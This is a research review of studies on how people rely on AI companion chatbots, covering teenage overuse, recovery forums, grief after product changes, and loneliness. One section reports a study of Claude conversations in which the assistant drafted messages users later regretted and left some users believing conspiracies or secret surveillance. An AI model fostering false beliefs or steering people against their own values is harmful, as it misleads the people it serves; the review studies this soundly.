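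Many teenagers who tried to quit Character.AI disapproved of how they had used it. People who lost a companion when a company changed its product often grieved, but some also thought the attachment had been bad for them. Some users who acted on Claude's advice regretted it soon afterwards.

### Why teenagers quit Character.AI

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, studied posts from January 2023 to April 2025 on r/CharacterAI, a general forum for the app's users. They searched for words such as "addict", "attach", "quit" and "unhealthy", then kept the 318 posts, from 291 accounts, whose writers gave their age as 13 to 17. This study was earlier and smaller than the one of 3,930 teenage posts, and some of the same researchers worked on both.

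The researchers set no threshold for heavy use. One teenager reported spending 89 hours on the app in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day, but most of the posts the researchers cite give no figure for time spent.

| What the post described | Posts, out of 318 |
|---|---|
| Frustration with use the writer saw as excessive, often with failure to stop | 60 |
| Realising that the app was affecting their life more than they had intended | 40 |
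| Asking how to quit | 36 |
| Worrying about whether their use was normal | 27 |
| Shame or embarrassment | 18 |
| Using the app less because of new friends, a relationship or other priorities | 18 |
| Leaving because the app had become too censored | 17 |
| Quitting and then going back | 15 |

The 60 frustrated posts are the clearest evidence of disapproval, because their writers judged their own use excessive and often wanted to stop, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. But they make up fewer than a fifth of the collection, even though the researchers searched for words such as "addict". The categories overlap, and some of the other writers may have disapproved of their use in other ways.

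The teenagers mostly regretted what the app had replaced. One had spent a whole summer talking to AI and got no closer to a real romance. Another had stopped drawing and writing fan fiction. A third had stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to Character.AI. Someone with these regrets could still think an hour a day would have been fine. But one teenager objected to the reliance itself, and wanted their "normal brain back" so that they could handle their feelings without bots.

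Other users left for reasons that don't imply disapproval, so the number who quit doesn't show how many regret their reliance. One teenager stopped role-playing after getting a boyfriend, because now they had "the real thing", and may not have regretted using the bots. Another quit in irritation when the app's filters began to block even hugs, because Character.AI now offered too little of what they wanted. New priorities and censorship account for up to 35 posts, nearly as many as the 40 about realising the app's effects. In their larger study, Namvarpour and colleagues also cite a user who left because the platform asked to verify their face.

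Going back is just as ambiguous, since a person might return because she can't help it or because she tried life without the chatbot and preferred life with it. The teenagers who wrote about returning mostly said they couldn't help it. One had deleted the app many times and reinstalled it whenever they felt low. But the search would probably have missed people who came back happily, since they would have had little reason to mention addiction or ask for help.

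### What people write on a recovery forum

In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) studied posts from 2023 to 2025 on two other forums. People on r/ChatbotAddiction discuss compulsive use, withdrawal and recovery, while those on r/AIDangers mostly discuss wider risks, such as job losses and human extinction. The researchers used language models to give each post one main theme.

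The researchers counted 176 posts about addiction, dependency and displaced relationships, 153 about relapse, recovery and support, and 72 about coping strategies. They report a total of 2,428 posts, but the themes add up to only 1,185, and they calculated their percentages from the smaller number. On that basis, 38.57 percent of posts concerned difficulties with self-regulation. That share depends heavily on how many posts came from each forum, which the researchers don't report, so it can't show how common such difficulties are among users.

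The individual accounts are more useful. One person had depended on AI for about a year when the bot produced something "so gross and triggering" that they felt overwhelming guilt and shame. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a possible turning point toward quitting. Another refused to continue with what they called a "toxic relationship simulator" because their mental health was already poor. A third deleted their AI and social media apps and tried to rebuild a daily routine with exercise and time with other people.

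Some complaints were about the quality of the chatbot's work. A few people had handed in AI-generated work that contained invented facts, and they felt embarrassed and less confident afterwards. They had good reason to regret relying on AI for those tasks, but might have been content to rely on a more accurate chatbot.

### Why another forum reports the opposite

People on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI post about their relationships with AI partners, most often ChatGPT. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the forum's posts from December 2024 to August 2025. The forum had more than 27,000 members at the time of the analysis. The study did not measure hours of use, but in 29.9 percent of the posts the relationship had lasted more than six months.

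Members described a clear net benefit in 25.4 percent of the posts in this study, a net harm in 3.0 percent and a mixture in 2.4 percent. The rest gave no overall verdict, although news of the study can give the impression that most members say they benefit. Among posts that did give a verdict, about 83 percent (25.4 ÷ 30.7) were positive. Members said they planned to continue the relationship in 25.8 percent of posts, and that they intended to cut down or quit in 0.7 percent, or about 11 posts.

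The large share of posts with no verdict isn't surprising. Of the 5,504 posts from eight AI companion forums examined in *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026), only 45 percent were about the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured words about relationships and attachment. In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' data, 71 percent of posts mentioned no harm, but the largest theme was pictures of couples, so many of the writers had no occasion to discuss harm.

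The exact percentages are also uncertain. The researchers used one language model to classify the posts, and when they repeated the task with another, the two sets of classifications agreed only moderately (an average correlation of 0.516 on questions with a single answer). Positive posts very probably did outnumber negative ones, given the wide gap between 25.4 and 3.0 percent, but the difference between 3.0 percent and, say, 5 is too small to rely on.

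A perceived net benefit falls short of endorsement, but a few members went further. One, who has borderline personality disorder, said they could "technically live without" their companion, Solin, but was thankful for him because talking to him left more energy for human friends. Another regularly asked their companion about the code and probabilities behind its answers, and found that this strengthened their feelings. This is unusually close to reflective endorsement, since the user looked for facts that might have undermined the attachment and still approved of it. However, those facts came from the chatbot, which may describe its own workings inaccurately.

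A third member panicked at the thought of losing a companion and wrote, "Some might call this emotional dependency (maybe it is), but I don't care." That sounds like Frankfurt's willing addict, but it could also be impatience with other people's labels.

The forums attract very different people, and the researchers then selected from them in different ways:

| Forum | Who has a reason to post | Which posts the researchers used |
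|---|---|---|
| r/MyBoyfriendIsAI | Adults who want to share an AI relationship without ridicule | The top-ranked posts |
| r/CharacterAI | Anyone who uses the app, including people annoyed by it | Posts by self-declared teenagers that contained words linked to overuse |
| r/ChatbotAddiction | People who think they have a problem with chatbots | Posts from 2023 to 2025, combined with posts from r/AIDangers |

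On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, moderators work to keep the forum supportive, and 28.5 percent of the posts sought validation from other members. Someone who regretted an AI marriage would probably leave, and if she did write about it there, members might not vote her post to the top. Selection bias would produce this contrast between the forums even if users of every chatbot had the same mix of opinions.

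Some people may also write on both kinds of forum at different times. A woman might introduce her AI boyfriend on one forum and ask on another the next year for help leaving him. None of these studies tracked accounts across forums, so they can't show how often people change their minds.

### When a company takes the chatbot away

Companies have made several changes that users did not choose:

- **Replika:** In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play. The next month it gave the feature back to people who had joined before the change.
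- **ChatGPT:** In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o, whose personality many users had become attached to. After protests it restored GPT-4o for paying users, then withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.
- **Character.AI:** In November 2025, the company began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18.

These changes are useful to researchers because people who lost access had not decided to leave, so their reactions include those of users who would never have joined a recovery forum. But people who reacted strongly are still much more likely to have posted.

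The grief that De Freitas and his colleagues found after updates to Replika and ChatGPT also appears on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. About 250 of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied there were about model updates and loss, and roughly 68 of those were about rupture and bereavement. Their data end in August 2025 and so cover only the first removal of GPT-4o.

One member had expected to be sad without GPT-4o but found the week "crushing in a way I was not expecting". People asked to predict their distress, as in OpenAI's survey, can therefore underestimate it as well as overestimate it.

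People also worked hard to keep their companions or get them back. One ChatGPT user applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to GPT-4o. Others kept logs of important conversations and wrote instructions to help a new model imitate the old one. Namvarpour and colleagues cite a user who built their own version of a platform because they could not bear to wait for access to return. These efforts show how badly people wanted the chatbot, but not whether they endorsed that desire, since Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts might both work a 13-hour shift for the drug.

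There is less evidence on Character.AI's limits. The last of the 318 posts by teenagers came seven months before the company began restricting chat for minors, though in 22 of them teenagers expressed frustration with earlier updates. One teenager in the larger study had used an app to manage their mental health and could no longer do so because they were a minor. The researchers suggest that such users wanted alternatives and time to adjust, so they may have objected to how the restrictions worked rather than to having any.

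### Does grief show approval?

Two people who lost companions differed on whether their attachments had been unhealthy. After GPT-4o's removal, a member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI felt as if a good friend had died, and wrote, "I do not consider our relationship to be 'unhealthy.'" A teenager on r/CharacterAI had just had several favourite characters deleted. In Namvarpour and colleagues' paraphrase of the post, the teenager knew that depending on the characters had been very unhealthy, but the loss still hurt.

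Both were grieving, but only the first defended the attachment. We know this because each of them added a judgment. Otherwise their posts would look much the same. Grief would be good evidence of endorsement only if people who approve of their reliance grieved far more often than people who don't, and there's no sign of that in these studies. Even on the forums about AI's harms, Zhu and colleagues found people who felt hurt and manipulated when an update changed their companion.

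Protest is somewhat better evidence of endorsement, because a person who campaigns for GPT-4o's return has at least decided to ask for it. But she may be objecting to the lack of warning, or to OpenAI removing something she had paid for. Someone who was already planning to leave her companion gradually could join the same campaign. Users who felt relieved when the company made the decision for them would be the strongest evidence against endorsement, but they have little reason to protest and may not post at all.

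Researchers could distinguish a valued attachment from withdrawal distress by asking users whether they would want to stop caring about the companion. A man who misses his late wife seldom wishes he no longer cared about her, whereas someone giving up cigarettes would usually be glad never to want one again. Like Frankfurt's willing addict, a user who misses her companion but would refuse a painless way to stop caring about it probably values the attachment. If she would gladly accept, her distress is closer to withdrawal.

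It would also help to ask users again months later, because panic and missing someone can feel alike in the first week. If a woman is sleeping well and seeing her friends six months after losing her companion, and still wants it back, her wish is better evidence that she values it than the same wish in the first week. But if she has stopped grieving, that doesn't show she didn't value it, since people also recover from the deaths of those they loved. She may still be glad of the time she had with it.

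The temporary removal of GPT-4o gave researchers an opportunity to study what users say after losing access. Users were without the model for a short time, and those who paid could then choose whether to return. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI ranked the day her companion came back among the five best days of her life. We would expect such relief from a happy reunion, but also from the end of withdrawal, so her view a month later would have been more informative.

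Wanting the same companion back, rather than just any chatbot, is a less reliable sign that users endorse their reliance. In the larger teenage study, one user could have recreated a character on another service but felt that it would not be the same companion. This suggests that the user was attached to that character and did not only want company. But attachment doesn't show endorsement, since people can also be attached to partners they know they should leave.

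### Regret after acting on Claude's advice

People can also regret one thing they did because of a chatbot while continuing to use it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Most of the conversations would not count as heavy use by any standard, and the researchers did not track people across conversations.

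The study measured disempowerment, meaning that a person ends up with false beliefs, makes moral judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Relying on an AI, or losing a skill because of it, doesn't count in itself. The study is relevant to endorsement because its standard depends partly on what the user values, regardless of how much they use AI.

The researchers usually couldn't tell from a conversation whether someone had acted against their values, so they mainly looked for the potential for disempowerment, such as a user asking Claude to make a series of personal decisions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of the second model's grades fell within one level of a human rater's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

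Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might give a user seriously false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment.

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, to learn what users thought at the time. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. These ratings measure only satisfaction, but they suggest that people often like help that could lead them away from their own values.

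About 0.018 percent of the December conversations, or roughly 270, contained signs that users had acted against their values. In one group of about 50, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, usually to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many soon regretted it. The researchers illustrate their reactions with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

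These people objected that the words weren't really theirs, which is a deeper complaint than bad advice. But many of the messages also led to rejection or a worse argument. If an ex-boyfriend had replied warmly, the sender might never have minded that Claude wrote the message. She might also regret that one message and still be happy to ask Claude for help with the next.

The study doesn't show the same users approving at first and regretting it later, because the ratings and the accounts of regret mostly come from separate sets of conversations. Among the rated conversations, those with signs that users had acted against their values received far fewer thumbs up than average, partly because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. The researchers think their figures are probably too low, since they could detect regret only if someone returned to the same conversation and told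 Claude about it.

Some users had no regrets because they still believed what Claude had told them. Signs that people had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048 percent of the December conversations. In one group of about 50, users had come to believe in conspiracies or secret surveillance, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still expressed these beliefs. Among rated conversations, this kind received more thumbs up than average. These users may have sincerely approved of relying on Claude, but their approval wasn't reflective endorsement, because they had important facts wrong.

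The study's most direct evidence of people rejecting their own reliance comes from another group of conversations, in which users consulted Claude about almost everything, including whether to shower or eat first. According to the summary, some kept returning compulsively after saying they intended to act independently. The researchers don't say how many, and they warn that the summaries, written by a language model, were not always faithful to the conversations.

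## Are lonelier and heavier users less content with their reliance?

Researchers have often checked whether lonelier people and heavier users have higher dependence scores or lower well-being, but seldom whether they approve of their reliance less than others do. For example, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou about companionship from AI, loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence. None of these topics covers whether people approve of their own reliance on a chatbot.

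Zhang and colleagues collected most of the necessary data from Character.AI users, but their intensity score combined pride with time spent, so we can't tell whether heavier users were less proud.

### The closest evidence

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) studied Reddit posts by Character.AI users. Users who were self-conscious about the hours they spent on it overwhelmingly thought those hours were a bad thing. Some called themselves addicted, meaning that the hours felt outside their control. Some recommended new hobbies as a way to cut down.

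This doesn't show that heavier users are more likely to object, because people who are happy with long hours have little reason to bring them up. The researchers also didn't compare posts by heavy and light users.

Milton and colleagues provide indirect evidence. People who described themselves as dependent on chatbots used them more often and were more likely to say they relied on them too much. But within that group, the frequent users and those who said they relied on chatbots too much could be different people.

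In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people took part. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 16 percent mentioned emotional support as a benefit, 12 percent mentioned emotional dependence as a harm, and 22 percent mentioned at least one of the two. About 6 percent (16 + 12 − 22) therefore mentioned both, compared with the roughly 2 percent (0.16 × 0.12) we would expect if the two were unrelated. So people who valued emotional support were more likely than others to worry about depending on it.

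Many of these worries were about the future. Of the 12 percent who raised dependence, fewer than half had seen it first-hand, in themselves or in others. A user can approve of how she relies on Claude today and still fear where it may lead. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears, which may have prompted people to name the downside of whatever they had just praised. Anthropic argues that the order of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because the link was much weaker for some other topics, such as economic gains and losses.

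Anthropic's report doesn't relate these answers to loneliness or hours of use. People who were not working were twice as likely as average to describe some experience of dependence. They may have had more time to talk to a chatbot or fewer colleagues to talk to.

Loneliness could push a user's judgment either way, because a lonely person may have more to gain from a chatbot than other people do, but also more reason to wish she had turned to someone else. One interviewee, a bereaved woman with no friends or family to confide in, valued Claude's patience with her grief. Another, from South Korea, had talked to Claude instead of to a friend during a difficult patch, lost the friend, and called this "a stupid choice".

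### Approval and objection can rise together

Suppose a researcher asks 100 light users and 100 heavy users of a companion app what they think of their reliance. These numbers are invented:

| Answer | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of their reliance | 60 | 65 |
| Want to cut down | 10 | 30 |
| Have no view | 30 | 5 |

Heavy users are slightly more likely than lighter users to approve of their reliance, and three times as likely to want to cut down. Both shares can be higher because far fewer heavy users have no view. This is plausible, since people who spend three hours a night on something have probably thought about it.

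Whether heavy users are less content than light users depends on what the researcher counts. They look slightly more content if she asks only about approval, but much less content if she asks only about cutting down. If she leaves out people with no view, approval is 86 percent (60 of 70) among light users and 68 percent (65 of 95) among heavy users.

A dependence score would hide all of this. Say that the light users average 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Among the heavy users, those who approve average 2.3, those who want to cut down average 3.0, and those with no view average 2.1. The average for all heavy users is then:

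(65 × 2.3 + 30 × 3.0 + 5 × 2.1) ÷ 100 = 2.5

Another group of heavy users could also average 2.5 if 90 people approve and average 2.5, five want to cut down and average 3.0, and five have no view and average 2.0. The researcher would report that dependence rises by a full point with heavy use for both groups, although 30 people in the first group want to cut down and only five in the second do.

People who approve of their reliance on an AI companion can still score well above the minimum on a scale that measures it. They could agree, for example, with statements like those in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) about spending more time with the companion than they initially intended and feeling bad without it.

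The example compares different people, so it wouldn't show that heavy use changes anyone's opinion of their reliance. Heavy users who manage to cut down become light users, perhaps contented ones, while those who try and fail remain heavy users. Many heavy users could therefore object to their reliance even if use never affected anyone's opinion of it.

### Why hours of use are a poor guide to loneliness

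Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 adults who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. They recruited participants through CloudResearch, as the OpenAI and MIT team did. The most common apps were Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The survey had no threshold for heavy use, and more than three-quarters of participants usually spent half an hour or less per session.

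The researchers asked why people started and kept using chatbots, what they talked about and how chatbots affected their relationships with other people. They also used questionnaires on loneliness, personality and problematic use. They did not ask whether people approved of their own reliance.

People with longer sessions were very slightly lonelier, as were heavier users in the OpenAI and MIT trial. The correlation in this survey was 0.101, which means that session length could account for only about 1 percent of the differences in loneliness (0.101 squared). People who used chatbots more often were not significantly lonelier. The extended version of the paper, *Chatbot Companionship* (2025), also reports a regression that explains about half of the differences in loneliness, mostly through things other than time of use:

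| Characteristic | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious or low | 0.358 |
| Size of social network | −0.316 |
| Problematic chatbot use | 0.166 |
| Agreeableness | −0.147 |
| Session length | 0.060 (not significant) |

The coefficients are in standard deviations, so someone whose neuroticism was one standard deviation higher would be about 0.36 standard deviations lonelier.

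The regression holds problematic use constant, so it doesn't show that long sessions are harmless. If long sessions lead to loss of control, and that leads to loneliness, the coefficient for session length would leave out that part of the effect. Liu and colleagues tested this route separately and found a small association through problematic use (0.018). But they measured everything at the same time, so loneliness may have come first.

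Session length was more strongly associated with loneliness among participants who gave higher ratings to how much they enjoyed the company of someone they were close to. For people with an average rating, each additional standard deviation of session length was associated with 0.060 more loneliness. The figure was 0.114 for people whose rating was one standard deviation above average and 0.006 for those one standard deviation below. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who value a close friend or partner may feel that time with a chatbot is time taken from them. Someone who felt that way would have good reason to regret their use. But the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the researchers describe their choice of model as exploratory.

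### Fulfilled and lonely users

Liu and colleagues also used a clustering method to sort the participants into seven groups with similar answers.

| Group | Share | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Adjusted Moderate Users | 23.0% | Average | Low |
| Fulfilled Dependent Users | 18.3% | High | Below average |
| Lonely Light Users | 14.6% | Average, despite the name | High |
| Lonely Moderate Users | 13.6% | Average | High |
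| AI-Wary Light Users | 11.9% | Average to low | Low |
| Socially Challenged Frequent Users | 10.9% | Average frequency, short sessions | High |
| Disengaged Light Users | 7.7% | Very low | Average |

About 39 percent of participants were in one of the three lonely groups, but the heaviest users were not among them. The Fulfilled Dependent Users had longer sessions than nearly every other group and said chatbots had improved their social lives. They and the Lonely Moderate Users had the highest scores for problematic use, so people with similar scores could be in very different situations.

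The researchers called one group "Fulfilled Dependent Users" because its members were less lonely than average and had adequate social lives, so the name doesn't show that they were content with their reliance. A Fulfilled Dependent User could still wish she had more control over her use, as her high problematic-use score might suggest, and a Lonely Moderate User could be grateful for a chatbot that gives him his only conversation of the day.

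The groups also overlap heavily. A silhouette score measures how much more closely people resemble their own group than the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average here was −0.04, so the typical participant was about as close to a neighbouring group as to their own. The seven groups usefully describe combinations that occur, but I wouldn't treat them as distinct types of user, or their shares as estimates of how common each type is.

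### Does chatbot use make people lonelier?

If chatbots gradually make people lonelier, even contented users might have a reason to reconsider. Folk and Dunn (2026) tested this in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* by surveying more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months, at four-month intervals. They asked how often participants used chatbots for social purposes, which included companionship and regular conversation as well as advice on life decisions. Between 26 and 30 percent reported such use in any one survey, so most of the sample at any time were not social users, let alone heavy ones.

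According to Hedrih, people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use had increased also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. The researchers measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a significant fall in connection.

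So the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to feelings of isolation changing more easily than a person's settled sense of being connected to others. Answers to a single question also vary more by chance than scores on a broader measure. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, and fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys.

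Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports a more encouraging result from a trial in China. Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly assigned 120 severely lonely college students either to use Replika or to receive their college's usual psychological support. Both groups were about equally lonely at the start, but the Replika group was significantly less lonely after one, three and five months. It also had less social anxiety and more confidence in social situations.

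These studies could both be right, because they compared different things:

- Lu and Guo's students were all severely lonely, while Folk and Dunn followed adults with all degrees of loneliness. Dunn herself says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people.
- The students followed a detailed plan for sharing feelings, having deep conversations and completing psychological assessments with Replika. Folk and Dunn's participants used chatbots however they liked, and some may have done so instead of calling a friend.
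- Lu and Guo assigned people to use Replika, so students who were about to become lonelier could not end up in that group by choosing it. Folk and Dunn accounted for events such as breakups and moves, but a friendship that was slowly fading could have caused both more chatbot use and more isolation.
- The students probably knew that Replika was the treatment under test, and may have reported feeling better partly because they expected to. Their classmates had counselling available, which isn't the same as having an equally intensive programme to follow.

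The choice of comparison matters in shorter trials too. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with first-semester students. Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student daily, and by about 2 percent both among those who texted a chatbot daily and among those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness can therefore fall after chatbot use even when the chatbot is a poor substitute for texting another student. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 21 days of use had no significant effect on people's social health.

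Chatbot users mostly report little change in their loneliness. *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (Verasight, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 496 Americans. In it, 10 percent said chatbots had made their loneliness better, 5 percent said worse, 45 percent said they had made no difference, and 40 percent had never used one. Among those who had used one, about 17 percent said better, 8 percent said worse and 75 percent said no difference. Most of these people were probably not heavy users, and someone whose isolation grew a little over four months might not notice it, or might not attribute it to the chatbot.

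Users' approval of their reliance could also fall as their well-being improves, or rise as it worsens. For example, one of the Chinese students might have felt less lonely and still hated needing an app.

### Do people like a chatbot less as they use it more?

The best experiment on repeated use measured how much people liked a chatbot separately from how much they wanted it (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot had been.

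In the first conversation, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. About half of that change came from people coming to like the colder versions more. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month.

Meanwhile, participants became sadder about ending their conversations, by about 2 points a week, although most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The warmer versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues see this as an early sign of the pattern found in some addictions, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

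Many good relationships also become less exciting as people grow more attached. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, whereas we would expect friends in a healthy friendship to feel more understood. A user who noticed that she wanted the conversations more but got less from them would have a reason to disapprove of her reliance. She might also decide that the conversations were still worth having, since helpfulness ratings did not decline in the same way.

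The trial involved very little use compared with that of people who depend on chatbots. Its twenty ten-minute conversations total 3 hours and 20 minutes, about as long as Joan uses her app in one evening.

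## Do users' judgments agree with their conversations, behaviour and later well-being?

Joan says her app helps her sleep, but a sleep tracker might show that she sleeps no better than before. If she approves of her reliance because she believes it helps her sleep, that result would give her a reason to reconsider. It wouldn't show that she disapproves, because she might decide that the companionship is worth the three hours anyway.

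Several teams have compared what users say with what they write, do or feel later, with mixed results. People who called ChatGPT a friend in OpenAI's survey also treated it more like one in conversation. Character.AI users, however, named entertainment as their purpose but described the chatbot as a companion. Neither comparison, nor any of the studies below, included a question about whether users approved of their reliance.

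### Replika users' posts before and after

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a study led by Yunhao Yuan of Aalto University in Finland, combines an analysis of Reddit posts with interviews of companion app users. The researchers could not assign people to use Replika for a year, so they ran a quasi-experiment comparing people who had chosen Replika with similar people who had not.

They searched Reddit's main Replika forum for people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" between January 2023 and February 2025, and found 3,451. They counted each person's first post on any Replika forum as the start of their use, then collected what that person had written anywhere on Reddit in the year before and the year after. They did the same for three comparison groups:

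- people who posted on forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini
- people who posted on forums about voice assistants, such as Amazon Alexa
- people who posted on forums about films or cute animals, and not about AI assistants

The researchers used each person's earlier posts to estimate how likely they were to be a Replika user, taking into account how often they posted, which words they used and how much distress they expressed. The researchers then compared people with similar estimates, which left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

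To measure loneliness, they trained a program on posts from a forum for lonely people and calculated the share of each person's posts that it labelled lonely. They used similar programs for depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts.

Yuan's team reports that Replika users' language about loneliness increased by 63 to 106 percent relative to the comparison groups, and their language about suicidal thoughts by 28 to 52 percent. These numbers make it sound as though Replika users became much lonelier. But the average changes in the same table suggest something else:

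| Language in posts | Replika users | ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini users | Voice-assistant users | Film and animal forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.03 | −0.43 | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.12 | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Depression | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Anxiety | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.06 |

The researchers label these figures as mean differences, but they appear to be proportional changes, so 0.03 would mean a 3 percent rise. If so, Replika users wrote about loneliness almost exactly as much as before, while the other groups wrote about it much less. Language about suicidal thoughts rose among Replika users and fell in the other groups. Language about depression and anxiety rose more among voice-assistant users than among Replika users.

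The falls in the comparison groups may be regression to the mean. The researchers matched people partly on how much distress they had expressed in the first year. Someone on a film forum who was as lonely as a typical Replika user that year might have been having an unusually bad year, and the next would probably be better. If Replika users are lonelier in general, that much loneliness would have been closer to normal for them. The groups could then diverge even if Replika had no effect.

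The team also compared how much each group changed over time. For loneliness, the changes differed by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points, or one extra lonely post in every 170 to 230. For suicidal thoughts, they differed by 0.61 to 1.39 points, or one extra post in every 70 to 165. Even a small rise in suicidal thinking would matter a great deal, if the posts measure it correctly.

### Why language in posts is an imperfect measure

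The programs respond to words, and someone who writes that Replika got her through a lonely winter uses many of the same words as someone who is lonely now. People who join a Replika forum may also write more about loneliness without feeling lonelier, because it is a normal subject there.

The programs were about 90 percent accurate in tests, but many of the posts they flag can still be mislabelled when what they detect is rare. Suppose that 20 of a person's 1,000 posts express loneliness, and that a program correctly labels 90 percent of the lonely posts and 90 percent of the rest. It would label 18 of the lonely posts as lonely, but also 98 of the other 980, so most of the posts it labelled lonely would not express loneliness. Similar mistakes in every group would partly cancel out when the groups are compared, but Replika users may write differently from people on a film forum, so the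 mistakes may differ too.

The start date is also uncertain. A person's first post on a Replika forum may come months after they installed the app, and trouble with the app is a common reason to join a forum. The search began a month before Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023. In this analysis, someone who first posted that month to mourn their companion would look like a new Replika user who had become unhappy.

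Yuan's team acknowledges that matching cannot rule out other causes, such as events in people's lives, and warns against applying the results to individual users.

### Eighteen interviews

The researchers also interviewed 18 adults in the United States who used Replika, Character.AI or other companion apps. They recruited these people separately, so the study can't show whether an interviewee's account matched their own posts. The interviewers asked about motives, habits, emotional effects, relationships and concerns. These questions were likely to draw out benefits and complaints, but interviewees did not have to give an overall verdict.

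Many participants described benefits. One man felt more confident and looked at life more positively. Another had run out of things to say to a friend, so he rehearsed with the fictional character most like her, which helped him organise his thoughts.

A woman aged between 18 and 24 gave a more conflicted account. Replika had taught her to stop rushing decisions, and she thought she had changed for the better. She no longer saw the need for a circle of friends, because "Replika is enough for me". Yet she had also tried to put human connection first, and said it never really worked and she ended up in bed alone, chatting with Replika. She would have looked content in a survey that recorded only her remark that Replika was enough, and like Frankfurt's unwilling addict in one that asked only about failed attempts to change.

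The interviews are generally more favourable to companion apps than the posts are. Both could be accurate, because a person can get comfort from an app on most nights and still be as lonely at the end of the year as at the start.

### Chats that other people coded

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed chats that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, which required less inference than studying public posts. They looked for signs of emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. They separately recorded harm, defined as bad consequences visible in the conversation.

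Signs of overreliance appeared in 72 of the 114 chat histories (63.2 percent), and harm appeared in 12 (10.5 percent). At least 60 of the 72 histories with signs of overreliance therefore showed no visible harm, so overreliance, as the researchers define it, is a poor reason on its own to conclude that a user is worse off. But some harm would never appear in a chat. For example, a user who stops answering her sister's calls may not mention it to Replika.

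Five annotators, rather than the users themselves, decided which behaviour counted. Someone who often asks a companion for comfort could therefore receive the label and still be happy with how they use it. The donors had earlier taken part in a survey of 303 people about how attached they were to their chatbots and how intense the relationship was, so researchers could in principle compare the annotators' labels with the donors' own answers.

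Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-played stories, which avoids some of the confusion between users and their characters in the Character.AI logs. But half of the 63 donors whose files had usable dates had histories that covered 0.1 days (2.4 hours) or less. We can't tell from one evening's chat whether a person always turns to the chatbot first, even if it shows that they wanted comfort that evening.

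### People can also expect too little

In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and three colleagues, people made the opposite error and underestimated how much an AI companion would reduce their loneliness. It helped about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a longer experiment, an AI companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week.

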